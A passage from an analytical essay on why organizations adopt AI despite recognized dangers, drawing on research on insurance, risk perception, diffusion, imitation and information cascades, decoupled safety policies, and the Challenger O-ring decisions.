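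Some insurers sell cover for AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a policy from Armilla with a limit of $25 million and one from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company with a limit of $50 million. Either would leave most of the $300 million in the example uninsured. Even if the law required AI developers to buy insurance, the largest harms might not be covered. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that insurers will almost certainly exclude catastrophic risks from such policies if the law lets them.

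Corporate buyers seem to know that they are taking a risk. For *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six countries. More than 90% believed they needed insurance against AI-related risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. The firms that used generative AI most, or had already had a serious incident, tended to be the most interested. We would expect this if companies knew about the danger, adopted anyway and wanted to limit their losses. However, the Geneva Association, which published the survey, is an insurance industry body, and respondents might not actually pay the higher premiums they said they would.

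There is also evidence that companies get L wrong. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, reports Erin Kenneally's view that most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies and that many have lost their old cover without realizing it. Kenneally's company sells risk evidence to insurers, so this is partly a sales pitch. But if she is even partly right, some firms are going ahead with AI because they wrongly assume an insurer will pay for their losses, and they can't weigh the risk rationally without knowing who bears the loss.

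### Why security staff and managers disagree

Suppose the heads of security and operations both accept every number in the example. If the company adopts the technology, the $10 million shows up in the operations budget. The head of security has a 5% chance of spending the next year explaining a breach, and gets little credit if nothing happens. If the company declines, the head of operations has to explain why costs are higher than a competitor's.

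A person who answers for incidents and a person who answers for missed gains could agree on every fact and still disagree about adoption. A company may even want to separate these roles, because someone whose job is to look for threats will find more of them than someone who is also trying to hit a sales target. A third person can then weigh the two views.

This arrangement works only if someone weighs both sides, but March and Shapira found that managers pay little attention to probability estimates. If the decider considers only whether the project will meet this year's target, the head of security's estimate has no effect, and one side decides alone in a system that looks balanced.

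### People don't judge risk and benefit separately

The inequality has separate terms for benefit and danger, and for most technologies the two are separate. For example, the chance that an agent leaks a password has little to do with how many hours it saves. But people tend to judge benefit and danger together.

Finucane and colleagues describe a study by Alhakami and Slovic (1994), which found that people who liked an activity judged its risks as low and its benefits as high, while people who disliked it did the opposite. One explanation, which Finucane and colleagues call the affect heuristic, is that people derive both judgments from a general feeling about the activity. A more analytical explanation is that someone asked about the risk of vaccines, for example, might subtract the benefits first and report a net figure.

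To separate these explanations, Finucane and colleagues asked 54 psychology students in Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants. Half had about five seconds for each rating, which left little time for analysis. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between risk and benefit ratings across people, where −1 means the two move in perfectly opposite directions and 0 means they are unrelated. The average was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation was −0.71 under time pressure and roughly zero without it. So when people had little time to think, those who rated an item as riskier had a stronger tendency to rate it as less beneficial. A separate analysis of each person's own ratings showed a smaller difference, which was only borderline significant.

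A second experiment tested the link more directly. Researchers gave 213 students in Oregon short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each student's texts made a single point, such as that the risk was low, and the student rated both risk and benefit on a ten-point scale before and after reading. Among those who read that nuclear power had a good safety record, the average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and the average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text didn't describe any benefits. When a text did change the rating it targeted, the other rating moved in the predicted direction only 45% of the time. It moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time and otherwise didn't change.

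Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the US and UK. Reading that a technology was high-risk lowered people's ratings of its benefit by about one point, and reading that it had high benefits lowered their ratings of its risk by about 0.6 points. But reading that it had few benefits didn't make them think it was riskier. The replication makes the basic effect much more credible. Efendic and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that feelings cause the effect. People may simply hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good".

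If the same thing happens at work, staff who worry about AI should also see less benefit in it. The best available test is partial. *Revisiting UTAUT for the Age of AI* (Wolfe, Price and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,257 employees of a multinational consulting firm and asked the 1,256 who used AI about eight attitudes toward it, including anxiety and whether they thought it helped their performance. Anxiety was inversely related to most of the other attitudes, which fits the prediction. But the survey didn't put these questions to employees who didn't use AI, who may include the most worried people. It also measured anxiety, not whether employees judged the technology dangerous to the company or its customers.

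This research weakens the idea that neither side is wrong. A manager who has just seen a vendor's presentation about savings will probably underestimate the danger, and an engineer who has just read an incident report will probably underestimate the savings. They can disagree more than their shared evidence justifies. In the worked example, a manager whose enthusiasm lowered the estimated probability from 5% to 2.5% would put the total expected loss at $8 million, less than the benefit, and could sincerely believe the project was good for everyone.

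### Staff use the tools too

If worried staff choose to use AI themselves, it's harder to describe adoption as something reckless managers impose on them. *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) used a survey of 2,257 employees at a single organization, apparently the same one, to test whether people who felt threatened by AI avoided it. The survey measured four kinds of threat: more or different work, loss of control over one's work, loss of skills, and loss of status.

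People who felt threatened by AI mostly didn't avoid it. Three of the four threats had no statistically significant relationship with AI use. People who felt more threatened by the fourth, loss of control, were slightly more likely to use AI (odds ratio 1.12, where 1 means no relationship). The content of the job mattered more. People whose work required a variety of skills were more likely to use AI (1.37), as were people with more autonomy (1.22). That makes sense if people use AI where it helps, although all eight factors together explained very little of who used it.

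The survey also fits the idea that decision-makers see things differently. Wolfe and colleagues found that 70% of directors used AI, compared with 50% of consultants, and Reich and colleagues found that directors felt less threat to their status and control. Neither paper can establish cause and effect. For example, people may feel a loss of control because their employer expects them to use AI. A threat to one's own job or skills also differs from a danger to the firm or its customers, so someone could score low on all four threats and still think the company's agents were likely to cause a disaster.

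Unapproved use is better evidence of what employees choose for themselves, because management didn't require it. Anagram surveyed 500 full-time US employees. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey*, 45% said they had used banned AI tools at work, 58% admitted to pasting sensitive data into AI models, and 40% said they would knowingly break company policy to finish a task faster. Anagram sells security training, so it benefits from alarming numbers. The article also doesn't report whether these employees thought the tools were dangerous, and some may have considered the ban unnecessary.

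Still, these employees face the same inequality as the company in the example, on a smaller scale. An employee who pastes a client's contract into a chatbot goes home an hour earlier. If the contract leaks, the client and the employer bear most of the loss. So staff can use AI while sincerely rating it as a danger to the company, for much the same reason that the company can deploy it despite recognizing a danger to its customers.

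### Adoption without a measured benefit

The rational account is least able to explain adoption when the benefit, B, is missing. That seems to be common, since nine in ten of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effect on productivity or employment. If the measured benefit is about zero, even a small expected loss should stop adoption.

A firm may reasonably pay to learn about a technology it expects to be valuable later, and a small benefit can justify a cheap trial. Executives who use AI for 1.5 hours a week probably wouldn't notice its effect on productivity even if there was one. Adoption also seems to follow perceived usefulness to some extent. In the Geneva Association's survey, fewer than 20% of respondents in Japan called generative AI "very useful", ratings were also low in France and Germany, and uptake was slower in all three countries (Carrier Management,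 2025). But the association attributes the slower uptake to lower trust, regulation, culture and resistance inside organizations. People may also rate a tool as less useful because they have barely used it.

If B can include benefits that nobody has measured yet, as these replies allow, then every adoption counts as rational, and the account no longer predicts what organizations will do.

Precautions are a better test, because a rational company should take the cheap ones even if it cares nothing about outsiders. In the worked example, cutting the probability from 5% to 1% saves the company $0.8 million, so any measure that did this for less would be worth buying. A written policy on what agents may do costs far less than that, so a much smaller reduction in risk would pay for it. Yet 56% of SailPoint's respondents worked at companies without one. External costs can't explain that, and neither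 can a large B, since a company can have both the benefit and the policy. Some of these companies may have judged that a policy would achieve nothing. Others probably never did the calculation and adopted agents because their competitors had.

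## Why do organizations copy each other's adoption decisions?

A company that can't tell whether AI agents will pay off can still see its competitors buying them. Whether that's a good reason to buy them too depends on what the competitors knew, which may have been very little.

### How innovations spread

Much of Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* is about why some innovations spread faster than others. According to the Open University's summary, people adopt an innovation more readily if they think it is better than what it replaces, if it fits their values and existing technology, if they find it easy to understand, and if they can try it before they buy it. Rogers's fifth factor is observability, or how easily other people can see the results.

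A chatbot does well on all five, but observability can mislead. A company will readily announce that an agent saved its staff 10,000 hours, but will say as little as it can about the customer records that leaked. As a result, other companies see more of the benefits than of the harm.

Rogers's five attributes don't include danger. Holak and Lehmann (1990), in *Purchase Intentions and the Dimensions of Innovation*, added perceived risk to the list in their model of what makes customers intend to buy something new. This is mostly risk to the buyers themselves, such as wasting money on a product that doesn't work, so harm to other people may not deter them.

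Rogers is also known for the S-shaped curve, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Contact between adopters and holdouts can produce this shape. If A is the share of firms that have adopted and r measures how persuasive the adopters are, then

new adoptions per year = r × A × (1 − A)

With r at 0.8, adoption grows by about 4 percentage points a year when 5% of firms have adopted, 20 points when 50% have, and 7 points when 90% have. Growth is slow at first because there are few adopters to learn from, and it slows again when few holdouts are left to persuade.

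But the same S-curve can appear when firms don't copy each other. Suppose the price of a technology falls steadily, and a few firms need it badly, most need it moderately and a few hardly need it. Each firm buys when the price drops below what the technology is worth to it, and total adoption again follows an S. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that adoption had more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022, with slow but accelerating growth outside the technology sector. This looks like the bottom half of an S-curve, which either copying or falling prices could produce.

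Rogers warned that diffusion research has a pro-innovation bias. Researchers tend to assume that everyone should adopt an innovation, quickly and without changing it, and that people who reject it are making a mistake. One reason is that an innovation that spreads is easier to study than one that fails, because it leaves plenty of adopters to interview. The bias matters a great deal when the innovation may be dangerous. A researcher who classifies a security engineer's objection as "resistance to change" has assumed that the engineer is wrong before looking at the evidence.

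### Pressure to look alike

Some sociologists put less weight on the innovation and more on the organizations around the adopter. DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a reprint of their 1983 paper, ask why organizations in the same field become so similar, a tendency they call institutional isomorphism. They describe three processes:

- Coercive pressure comes from organizations that others depend on, such as a government or a large customer. A supplier might buy an AI system because its biggest client demands faster quotes.
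- Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. A hospital that doesn't know what to do about AI copies a hospital that seems to know.
- Normative pressure comes from the professions. Managers who took the same courses and attend the same conferences bring the same ideas of good practice to different employers.

DiMaggio and Powell expected organizations with ambiguous goals and poorly understood technology to become alike faster. Many AI projects have both. If the goal is "become an AI-first company", it's hard to say what would count as failure, and copying a respected competitor is at least easy to defend to the board.

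All three pressures can also spread precautions. A regulator can require safety tests, and a professional body can teach its members to refuse unsafe work. Isomorphism predicts that organizations will be alike, but whether they are reckless or cautious depends on what the regulators, leaders and professions in their field favor.

*Managerial Fads and Fashions* (Abrahamson, 1991) explains how innovations can spread even when they don't help the organizations that adopt them. Most research at the time assumed that organizations choose freely and know fairly well what an innovation will do for them. Abrahamson relaxed those assumptions and considered whether adopters imitate each other or are influenced by organizations outside their group.

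| | Adopters don't imitate | Adopters imitate |
|---|---|---|
| The group decides for itself | Efficient choice | Fad |
| Outside organizations drive it | Forced selection | Fashion |

The top-left case is the only one in which wide adoption is good evidence that the innovation works. In a fad, firms copy other firms like themselves. In a fashion, they copy what outsiders promote. In *Management fashion*, Abrahamson (1996) names the main promoters as consulting firms, management gurus, the business press and business schools. These fashion setters compete to sense what managers are starting to want and then present it as the forefront of progress. For example, a consultant who tells a nervous chief executive that every serious company needs an AI strategy is partly repeating the chief executive's own worry.

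Abrahamson also argued that the processes behind efficient and inefficient adoption may coexist. For example, a law firm may save time on first drafts by using a chatbot, but buy an AI hiring tool only because other law firms have one.

### Early adopters and late adopters

The classic evidence comes from American city governments. Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker (1983), in *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations*, studied the spread of civil service reform between 1880 and 1935. The reform required cities to hire staff by merit, usually through exams, instead of handing out jobs as political favors. Cities adopted it quickly where their state required it. Elsewhere, characteristics such as a city's size and share of immigrants predicted early adoption, but they lost their predictive power over time. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that early cities adopted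 the reform to solve local problems, while later ones did so because a proper city was by then expected to have it.

This inference is reasonable but indirect, because Tolbert and Zucker didn't observe motives. City characteristics would also stop predicting adoption if the reform had become so cheap or so well understood that it suited almost any city.

Evidence of copying is stronger when late adopters use a practice differently from early ones. In *Customization Or Conformity?*, Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) looked for this difference in how more than 2,700 US hospitals adopted total quality management, a set of methods for reducing errors and improving work processes. They used survey answers and archival data on efficiency and legitimacy. Early adopters customized the methods to become more efficient, while later adopters gained legitimacy by adopting the standard version.

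According to AcaWiki's *Customization or conformity?*, a summary of the study, Westphal and colleagues predicted that having more partner hospitals with quality programs would make late adopters conform more and early adopters conform less. They also predicted that hospitals that conformed more would have greater legitimacy but lower efficiency. The results strongly supported their framework. Early adopters apparently learned from their partners how to adapt the methods, while late adopters learned what a respectable program looked like.

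Managers can benefit from copying other organizations even if their own organizations don't. Staw and Epstein (2000) found that large companies associated with popular management techniques performed no better economically than others, but had better reputations and paid their chief executives more.

Late adopters tend to take the standard version, which is a problem when the technology is dangerous. They can copy the decision to adopt without doing the work that made it reasonable. Suppose a bank spends a year testing an agent against its own payment system and limits it to refunds below $200. A second bank then installs the same agent because the first one did, but it has a different payment system, keeps the vendor's default settings and does no testing of its own.

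### How a cascade starts

Firms can also copy each other when they care only about making the right choice. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that this can happen through an information cascade, in which each firm does best by following earlier firms, whatever its own evidence suggests.

Suppose firms decide one at a time whether to adopt a technology that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each firm sees whether earlier firms adopted it, but not why. Each also has private evidence, such as an assessment by its own staff, which is right 70% of the time. A firm adopts if it thinks the technology is more likely good than bad, and tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced. Now suppose the technology is bad.

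1. The first firm has only its staff's assessment. The staff wrongly approve with probability 0.3, and the firm adopts.
2. The second firm infers that the first firm's staff approved. If its own staff approve too (0.3), it adopts. If they object (0.7), the two assessments cancel out and it tosses a coin, which leads it to adopt with probability 0.35. In total it follows the first firm with probability 0.65.
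3. The chance that both adopt is therefore 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195.
4. The third firm now adopts even if its staff object.

In the fourth step, the third firm is right to overrule its staff, given what it knows. Two adoptions in a row have a probability of 0.595 if the technology is good and 0.195 if it's bad. An objection from the third firm's staff has a probability of 0.3 if it's good and 0.7 if it's bad. Multiplying gives 0.1785 for good and 0.1365 for bad, so the firm puts the chance that the technology is good at about 57%.

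The fourth firm realizes that the third would have adopted either way, so it learns nothing from the third firm's decision. It faces the same choice as the third firm and also adopts, as does every firm after it.

The first two firms both reject the bad technology with probability 0.595, which starts a correct cascade, and both adopt it with probability 0.195, which starts a wrong one. They split with probability 0.21, which leaves the third firm in the same position as the first. The probability that the wrong cascade eventually wins, with every later firm adopting the technology, is therefore 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 0.247.

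More accurate evidence helps, but less than one might hope:

| Accuracy of each firm's evidence | Chance that a firm deciding alone is wrong | Chance of ending in the wrong cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% |

Firms copy each other because each does better by copying than by deciding alone, but the industry as a whole does much worse than it could. If 25 firms pooled independent assessments that were each 70% accurate and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

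### Where the staff's knowledge goes

Suppose 100 firms are in the wrong cascade and staff assessments are 70% accurate. All 100 firms have adopted the technology, even though the staff at about 69 of them, on average, have correctly concluded that it is bad. Nobody has been reckless, and each manager may have read the staff's assessment carefully before overruling it.

The 69 objections would settle the question if anyone could see them together, but each is visible only inside one company. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare this with a world where firms see each other's evidence as well as their decisions. In that world, other firms can still see an assessment that was overruled, and enough objections eventually change what firms do. A firm that copies others without publishing its own assessment therefore creates a kind of negative externality, because later firms have to decide without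 that assessment.

The order in which firms decide also matters. If the best-informed firm goes first, the second firm copies it instead of using its own evidence, even if the first firm's evidence is only slightly better. A whole industry can then follow one firm's assessment. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that later firms would be better off if the first firm were slightly less well informed than the rest, because the second firm would then use its own evidence.

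The model is not biased toward adopting dangerous technologies. When the technology is good, about a quarter of runs end with everyone wrongly rejecting it. In practice, the bias toward adoption probably arises because firms see adoptions more easily than refusals. A company holds a launch event for its new AI assistant but seldom announces the one it tested and turned down. A firm that doesn't account for these unseen refusals will treat the launches as stronger evidence than they are.

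### Why cascades break

In the basic model, a wrong cascade lasts forever, but a little new public evidence can break it. Every firm knows that the cascade rests on two early decisions, however many firms have joined since, and that one of those decisions may have been a coin toss. The third firm in the example was only 57% confident that the technology was good when it overruled its staff. If a negative public report then appears, and such reports are right 60% of the time, that confidence drops to about 47% and the firm follows its staff's assessment instead. The report can break the cascade even if it is weaker evidence than any one staff's assessment, because every firm can see it.

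More frequent public reports raise the chance that a cascade settles on the correct decision. In one of Bikhchandani and colleagues' calculations, 1,000 people decide in turn, each with private evidence that is 75% accurate. The chance of ending in the correct cascade is 81% with no public reports, 86% with an average of one over the whole sequence, and 98% with an average of ten.

They also cite a real reversal among 84 corn growers in a New Mexico village. A hybrid seed yielded three times as much as the old one, and the share of growers using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3% because the villagers thought the corn tasted worse. An outsider judging the seed by its 1947 adoption rate would have mistakenly considered it a success.

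However, noisy public information released before the first decision can leave some firms worse off, because it makes the early decisions less informative to everyone else. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of sketchy reports about the benefits of oat bran, which may have started a fad. A poorly sourced claim about what AI agents can do might have the same effect.

This fragility makes it hard to explain AI adoption as a cascade about danger. Most S&P 500 firms list AI as a material risk in their public filings. If the cascade continued only because firms kept their worries private, disclosure on that scale should have at least slowed it.

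A cascade about benefits is more plausible. A company whose pilot was disappointing may suppose that its rivals know something it doesn't, while they suppose the same about it. But Yotzov and colleagues' finding that most executives had seen no effect on productivity was public too. That should have weakened such a cascade, yet adoption by large US companies kept rising in 2026. Perhaps better models gave firms a new reason to buy. Otherwise, something more durable than a cascade is keeping adoption going, such as pressure from customers, investors or bosses, which grows as more firms adopt.

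### Adopting a policy without changing the work

Organizations copy safety measures as well as technologies, and may adopt the measures only on paper. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguish an organization's formal structure (its departments, policies and procedures) from its daily work. They argue that organizations often adopt a structure because it makes them look legitimate, which benefits them whether or not it improves the work. Technologies can serve the same purpose. Using an accepted technique makes an organization look modern and, Meyer and Rowan add, "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence."

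A structure adopted for appearances may get in the way of the work. Meyer and Rowan argue that organizations deal with this by decoupling, which means separating the structure from the work. They delegate tasks to professionals, keep goals vague and avoid collecting data that would reveal how well the work is going. Everyone assumes colleagues are acting in good faith, and outsiders such as accreditors and boards often accept the structure at face value.

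Suppose a company adopts a policy that a human must approve every payment an AI agent makes. The agent proposes 900 payments a day, and one employee has an hour to approve them, which leaves four seconds for each. The employee clicks "approve" 900 times. The auditor can read the policy, but the agent is effectively making the payments alone.

This can happen without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan insist that the confidence inside such organizations is in no way fraudulent, and that it may even be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts. They don't judge whether decoupling is good or bad overall. That neutrality was fair when they wrote about schools that avoid measuring how much students learn, but it's harder to defend for a safety rule, which is valuable only for what it changes.

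Their theory predicts that companies will avoid inspecting the policies they adopted for show. So we can't learn much about a company's precautions from a survey question about whether it has an AI policy, like SailPoint's. SailPoint's totals also don't show whether the companies with a policy were the ones that could check on their agents. It would be more useful to ask companies how many agent actions a reviewer rejected last month and whether the policy has ever stopped a project.

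Firms can also decouple the technology itself, adopting it only for show. If a chief executive announces an AI transformation but staff keep working as before, adoption figures exaggerate both the danger and the benefit. The worst case is a firm that lets an agent move money while its safety policy exists only on paper.

### Are firms copying each other on AI?

IBM's 2025 survey of 2,000 chief executives found that 64% said the risk of falling behind drives them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. These executives come close to admitting that they feel pressure to imitate other organizations, though "some technologies" is broader than AI, and IBM sells both AI and advice about it. Only 37% said it was better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow", so many of the executives apparently felt a pressure they didn't approve of.

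Interviews also suggest that peers encourage adoption, but they show peers slowing it down too. *Making Sense of AI Limitations* (2025), an interview study of how individuals' perceptions affect their organizations' readiness for AI, labeled some of its material "FoMO influences adoption", where FoMO is the fear of missing out. Other labels include peer pressure against automation and collective learning through experimentation with colleagues. These influences can coexist, and we can't tell from interview labels which has the largest effect.

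Some executives have made AI use compulsory. In April 2025, Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff in a memo that using AI was now a baseline expectation, and that teams asking for more people must first show why AI couldn't do the work. About three weeks later Luis von Ahn, the head of the language-learning company Duolingo, announced a very similar rule on hiring. Von Ahn may have copied Lütke, or both may have reacted to the same improvement in AI. A mandate makes using AI what Rogers calls an authority decision, so an employee's use of the tool is no longer evidence that the employee thinks it's a good idea.

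*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* found that technology companies with more advanced AI adoption tended to have a high Tobin's q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. If investors are rewarding adoption, other executives have a reason to follow regardless of their own test results. But a company with a high share price can also more easily afford AI and the people who understand it, so the high valuation may have led to the adoption instead.

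The same paper found a J-curve in profitability among firms that had integrated AI deeply into their business processes: profits tend to dip before they rise. It found little effect on productivity. A J-curve makes other firms' results hard to interpret. A rival whose profits have dipped looks like a failure even if it will profit later, and a company whose project is failing can assume that its losses are temporary.

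Copying may not fully explain how organizations adopt AI, because deep adoption is still limited. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI in organizations, lists a study of S&P 500 firms from 2016 to 2025 in which 11% had AI deeply integrated in their business processes and another 10% used it in production or service delivery. It's easier to copy a rival's announcement than its redesigned business. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of firms that use ChatGPT, separates the question of which firms adopt it from how its use spreads among their workers. Researchers on peer pressure need to make the same distinction, because a rival's purchase could explain why a company signed a contract without explaining why its accountants use the product every day.

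### When copying is sensible

Much imitation is a way of learning from other organizations' experience. A small company can't afford to test every AI product, so a competitor's decision to renew its contract after a year is useful information. Even in the cascade model, copying lowers a firm's chance of error from 30% to 25%. The studies that *From the firm- to the application-level* reviews also suggest that adopters often have something worth copying. One, on the EU and the US, found that AI raised labor productivity by about 4%.

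But the gains in that study went mostly to large firms, which also accounted for most of the extra growth in another study, on the US from 2010 to 2018. A 40-person company that copies a multinational may be copying something that works only for multinationals. Sensible imitators should therefore pay more attention to firms like themselves than to famous ones.

Knowledge can also spread when people change jobs. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) argues that a firm's economic exposure to AI depends partly on its position in the network of job moves that spreads skills and practical know-how. An engineer who changes jobs can tell the new employer which agents failed at the old one and why. In the cascade model, this is private evidence that other firms can't get from adoption decisions alone. Two companies linked in this way might adopt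 the same system within months of each other, and an outside observer could easily mistake this for blind copying.

Adoption dates alone can't show whether firms in an industry are learning from each other, copying each other, or reacting to the same events. When a lab releases a much better model, 50 insurers may buy it in the same quarter without looking at each other. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what each firm's own tests had shown and what its staff had concluded before it decided. If firms with bad pilot results adopt as often as firms with good ones once a few rivals have adopted, they are probably ignoring their own evidence. Researchers would also need to see how firms respond when a rival's project fails. A firm that was learning from the rival should reconsider, while one that adopted only for appearances can continue until the rival publicly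 drops the technology.

In an experiment, researchers could tell one randomly chosen group of managers how many competitors had adopted an AI agent, and tell another group the same number along with what those competitors had found, including breaches and abandoned projects. If the two groups made the same decisions even when the findings were bad, managers would be relying mostly on the number of adopters.

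## How do known dangers come to be accepted as normal?

A company can also get used to a danger without copying anyone. If it makes an exception to a safety rule and nothing goes wrong, the rule starts to look too strict, and the next exception is easier to defend. Diane Vaughan developed her theory of this process, the normalization of deviance, by studying the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board.

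### The seals on the boosters

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the ground. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built each booster in segments. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments, with a primary ring and a secondary ring as backup in each joint. According to the Rogers Commission's official *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas from the burning fuel to touch the rings. Any erosion was therefore a departure from the design.

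The first warning came before the shuttle had flown. In a 1977 pressure test, the joint opened by up to 0.052 inches instead of closing as Thiokol had calculated. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reported that leaving the design unchanged would be "unacceptable". Thiokol's engineers didn't think the test proved there would be significant problems, and the design stayed the same.

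After flights began, the shuttle often came back with damaged rings, and NASA kept accepting more damage:

| Flight | What engineers found afterward | What NASA accepted |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | A primary ring had lost 0.053 inches | The next flight went ahead, and its top-level review didn't hear about the erosion |
| February 1984 | Two primary rings had eroded | Erosion of up to 0.090 inches, because a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had sealed in a laboratory |
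| January 1985 | Soot had passed primary rings, and heat had reached a secondary ring for the first time | A condition that Thiokol called "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had lost 0.032 inches | Further flights, each with a waiver |

Thiokol estimated that hot gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of an O-ring, which left a margin of only about 5%. The April 1985 flight came back with nearly twice the estimated maximum erosion. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which is supposed to stop flights until someone solves the problem or shows that it won't recur. He then waived the constraint for the next six flights and for *Challenger*'s final flight.

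Mulloy based the waivers on the engineers' explanation of the failure. The ring that failed was in a joint at the booster's nozzle, and they concluded that it had never been able to seal. They thought the leak test before launch had missed the fault because it used too little air pressure, and that a stronger test would catch it. But Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the analysis for the joints between segments was suspect too, including the joint whose failure destroyed *Challenger*.

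The stronger leak test also caused damage, because the air blew holes in the putty that protected the rings, and hot gas could then reach them. At the nozzle joints, the share of flights with ring problems rose from 12% to 56% after the test pressure went from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, and to 88% after it went to 200. NASA and Thiokol knew this could happen, but they wanted to be sure the joints passed the test.

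### How an exception became the standard

Vaughan (1996), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, retells these decisions from the point of view of the engineers and managers who made them. The same cycle kept repeating:

1. A test or flight produces a sign of danger, such as an eroded ring.
2. Engineers and managers acknowledge the possible danger and review the evidence.
3. They conclude that the damage is tolerable and widen the limit to include it.
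4. The shuttle flies again and returns safely.
5. The wider limit becomes the baseline for judging the next sign of danger.

People compared each problem with the last one they had accepted, so nobody ever had to approve the whole change from no erosion to a ring that didn't seal. As Vaughan told Times Higher Education, behavior that outsiders consider deviant can become normal to people inside an organization.

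In *System Effects*, a later book chapter, Vaughan explains why the damage didn't look alarming at the time. A flight with little or no damage often followed a bad one, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem. Other incidents seemed too unusual to happen again. The January 1985 flight, for example, followed what Thiokol called the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Eventually damage became so common that it seemed to show the boosters were working as usual.

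Senior officials might have broken the cycle, but they saw little of the evidence. Thiokol's analysis of the January 1985 flight was 18 pages long in one review and warned that cold made leaks more likely. By the top-level review, it was a one-page chart that didn't mention temperature. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that an organization's layers can obscure how serious a problem is even if nobody is trying to hide it.

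### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature could fall to 18°F overnight. The forecast for the planned launch time was 26°F. No shuttle had flown with its rings colder than 53°F, their temperature on the January 1985 flight that had leaked so much soot. Cold rubber is stiff, so a cold ring is slower to fill a gap as it opens. In Thiokol's tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes.

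In a conference call that evening, Thiokol recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior official at Marshall, said he was "appalled". Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. According to Boisjoly, a senior manager then asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his "engineering hat" and put on his "management hat". Lund changed his position, and Thiokol recommended launching.

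Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. On the evening before the Challenger launch, he said, Thiokol had tried to prove that the motor wouldn't work, and it couldn't. Hardly any warning about a rare failure could meet that standard, since the motor's O-rings had held on every previous flight.

Someone on the call also pointed out that a flight at 75°F had leaked soot, which suggested that temperature didn't matter much. But the group was comparing only the flights with damage. Of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, three had damage in the joints between segments, while all four flights at 63°F or below did. If the damage had been scattered at random among the 24 flights, the chance of the seven damaged ones including the four coldest would have been about 1 in 300. It's easier to choose the right comparison after an accident,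 but the engineers had already singled out temperature, and NASA and Thiokol had the data.

### Were the managers gambling?

Vaughan argued that engineering analysis and a series of safe flights had convinced both engineers and managers that the shuttle's O-rings were an acceptable risk. She rejected the view, held by many, that managers knew the danger of the Challenger launch and took a chance to keep to the schedule. "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'," she wrote, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She also found no broken rules, according to a summary by Psych Safety. Others blamed groupthink, a tendency to suppress doubts for the sake of agreement, which was the dominant theory until Vaughan's book, according to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*.

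Good evidence supports her account. Boisjoly, who fought the launch harder than almost anyone, testified that he had been comfortable flying under normal conditions, because tests suggested that the rings would stay in contact during the first moments of ignition. NASA always halted flights for faults it considered a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct. And Hardy, though appalled by Thiokol's recommendation, said he wouldn't launch against it. These people seem to have cared about the danger but misjudged it.

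The Commission also found evidence for the rival view. It concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its own engineers, "to accommodate a major customer". The original contract was worth an estimated $800 million, and Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the work to a competitor.

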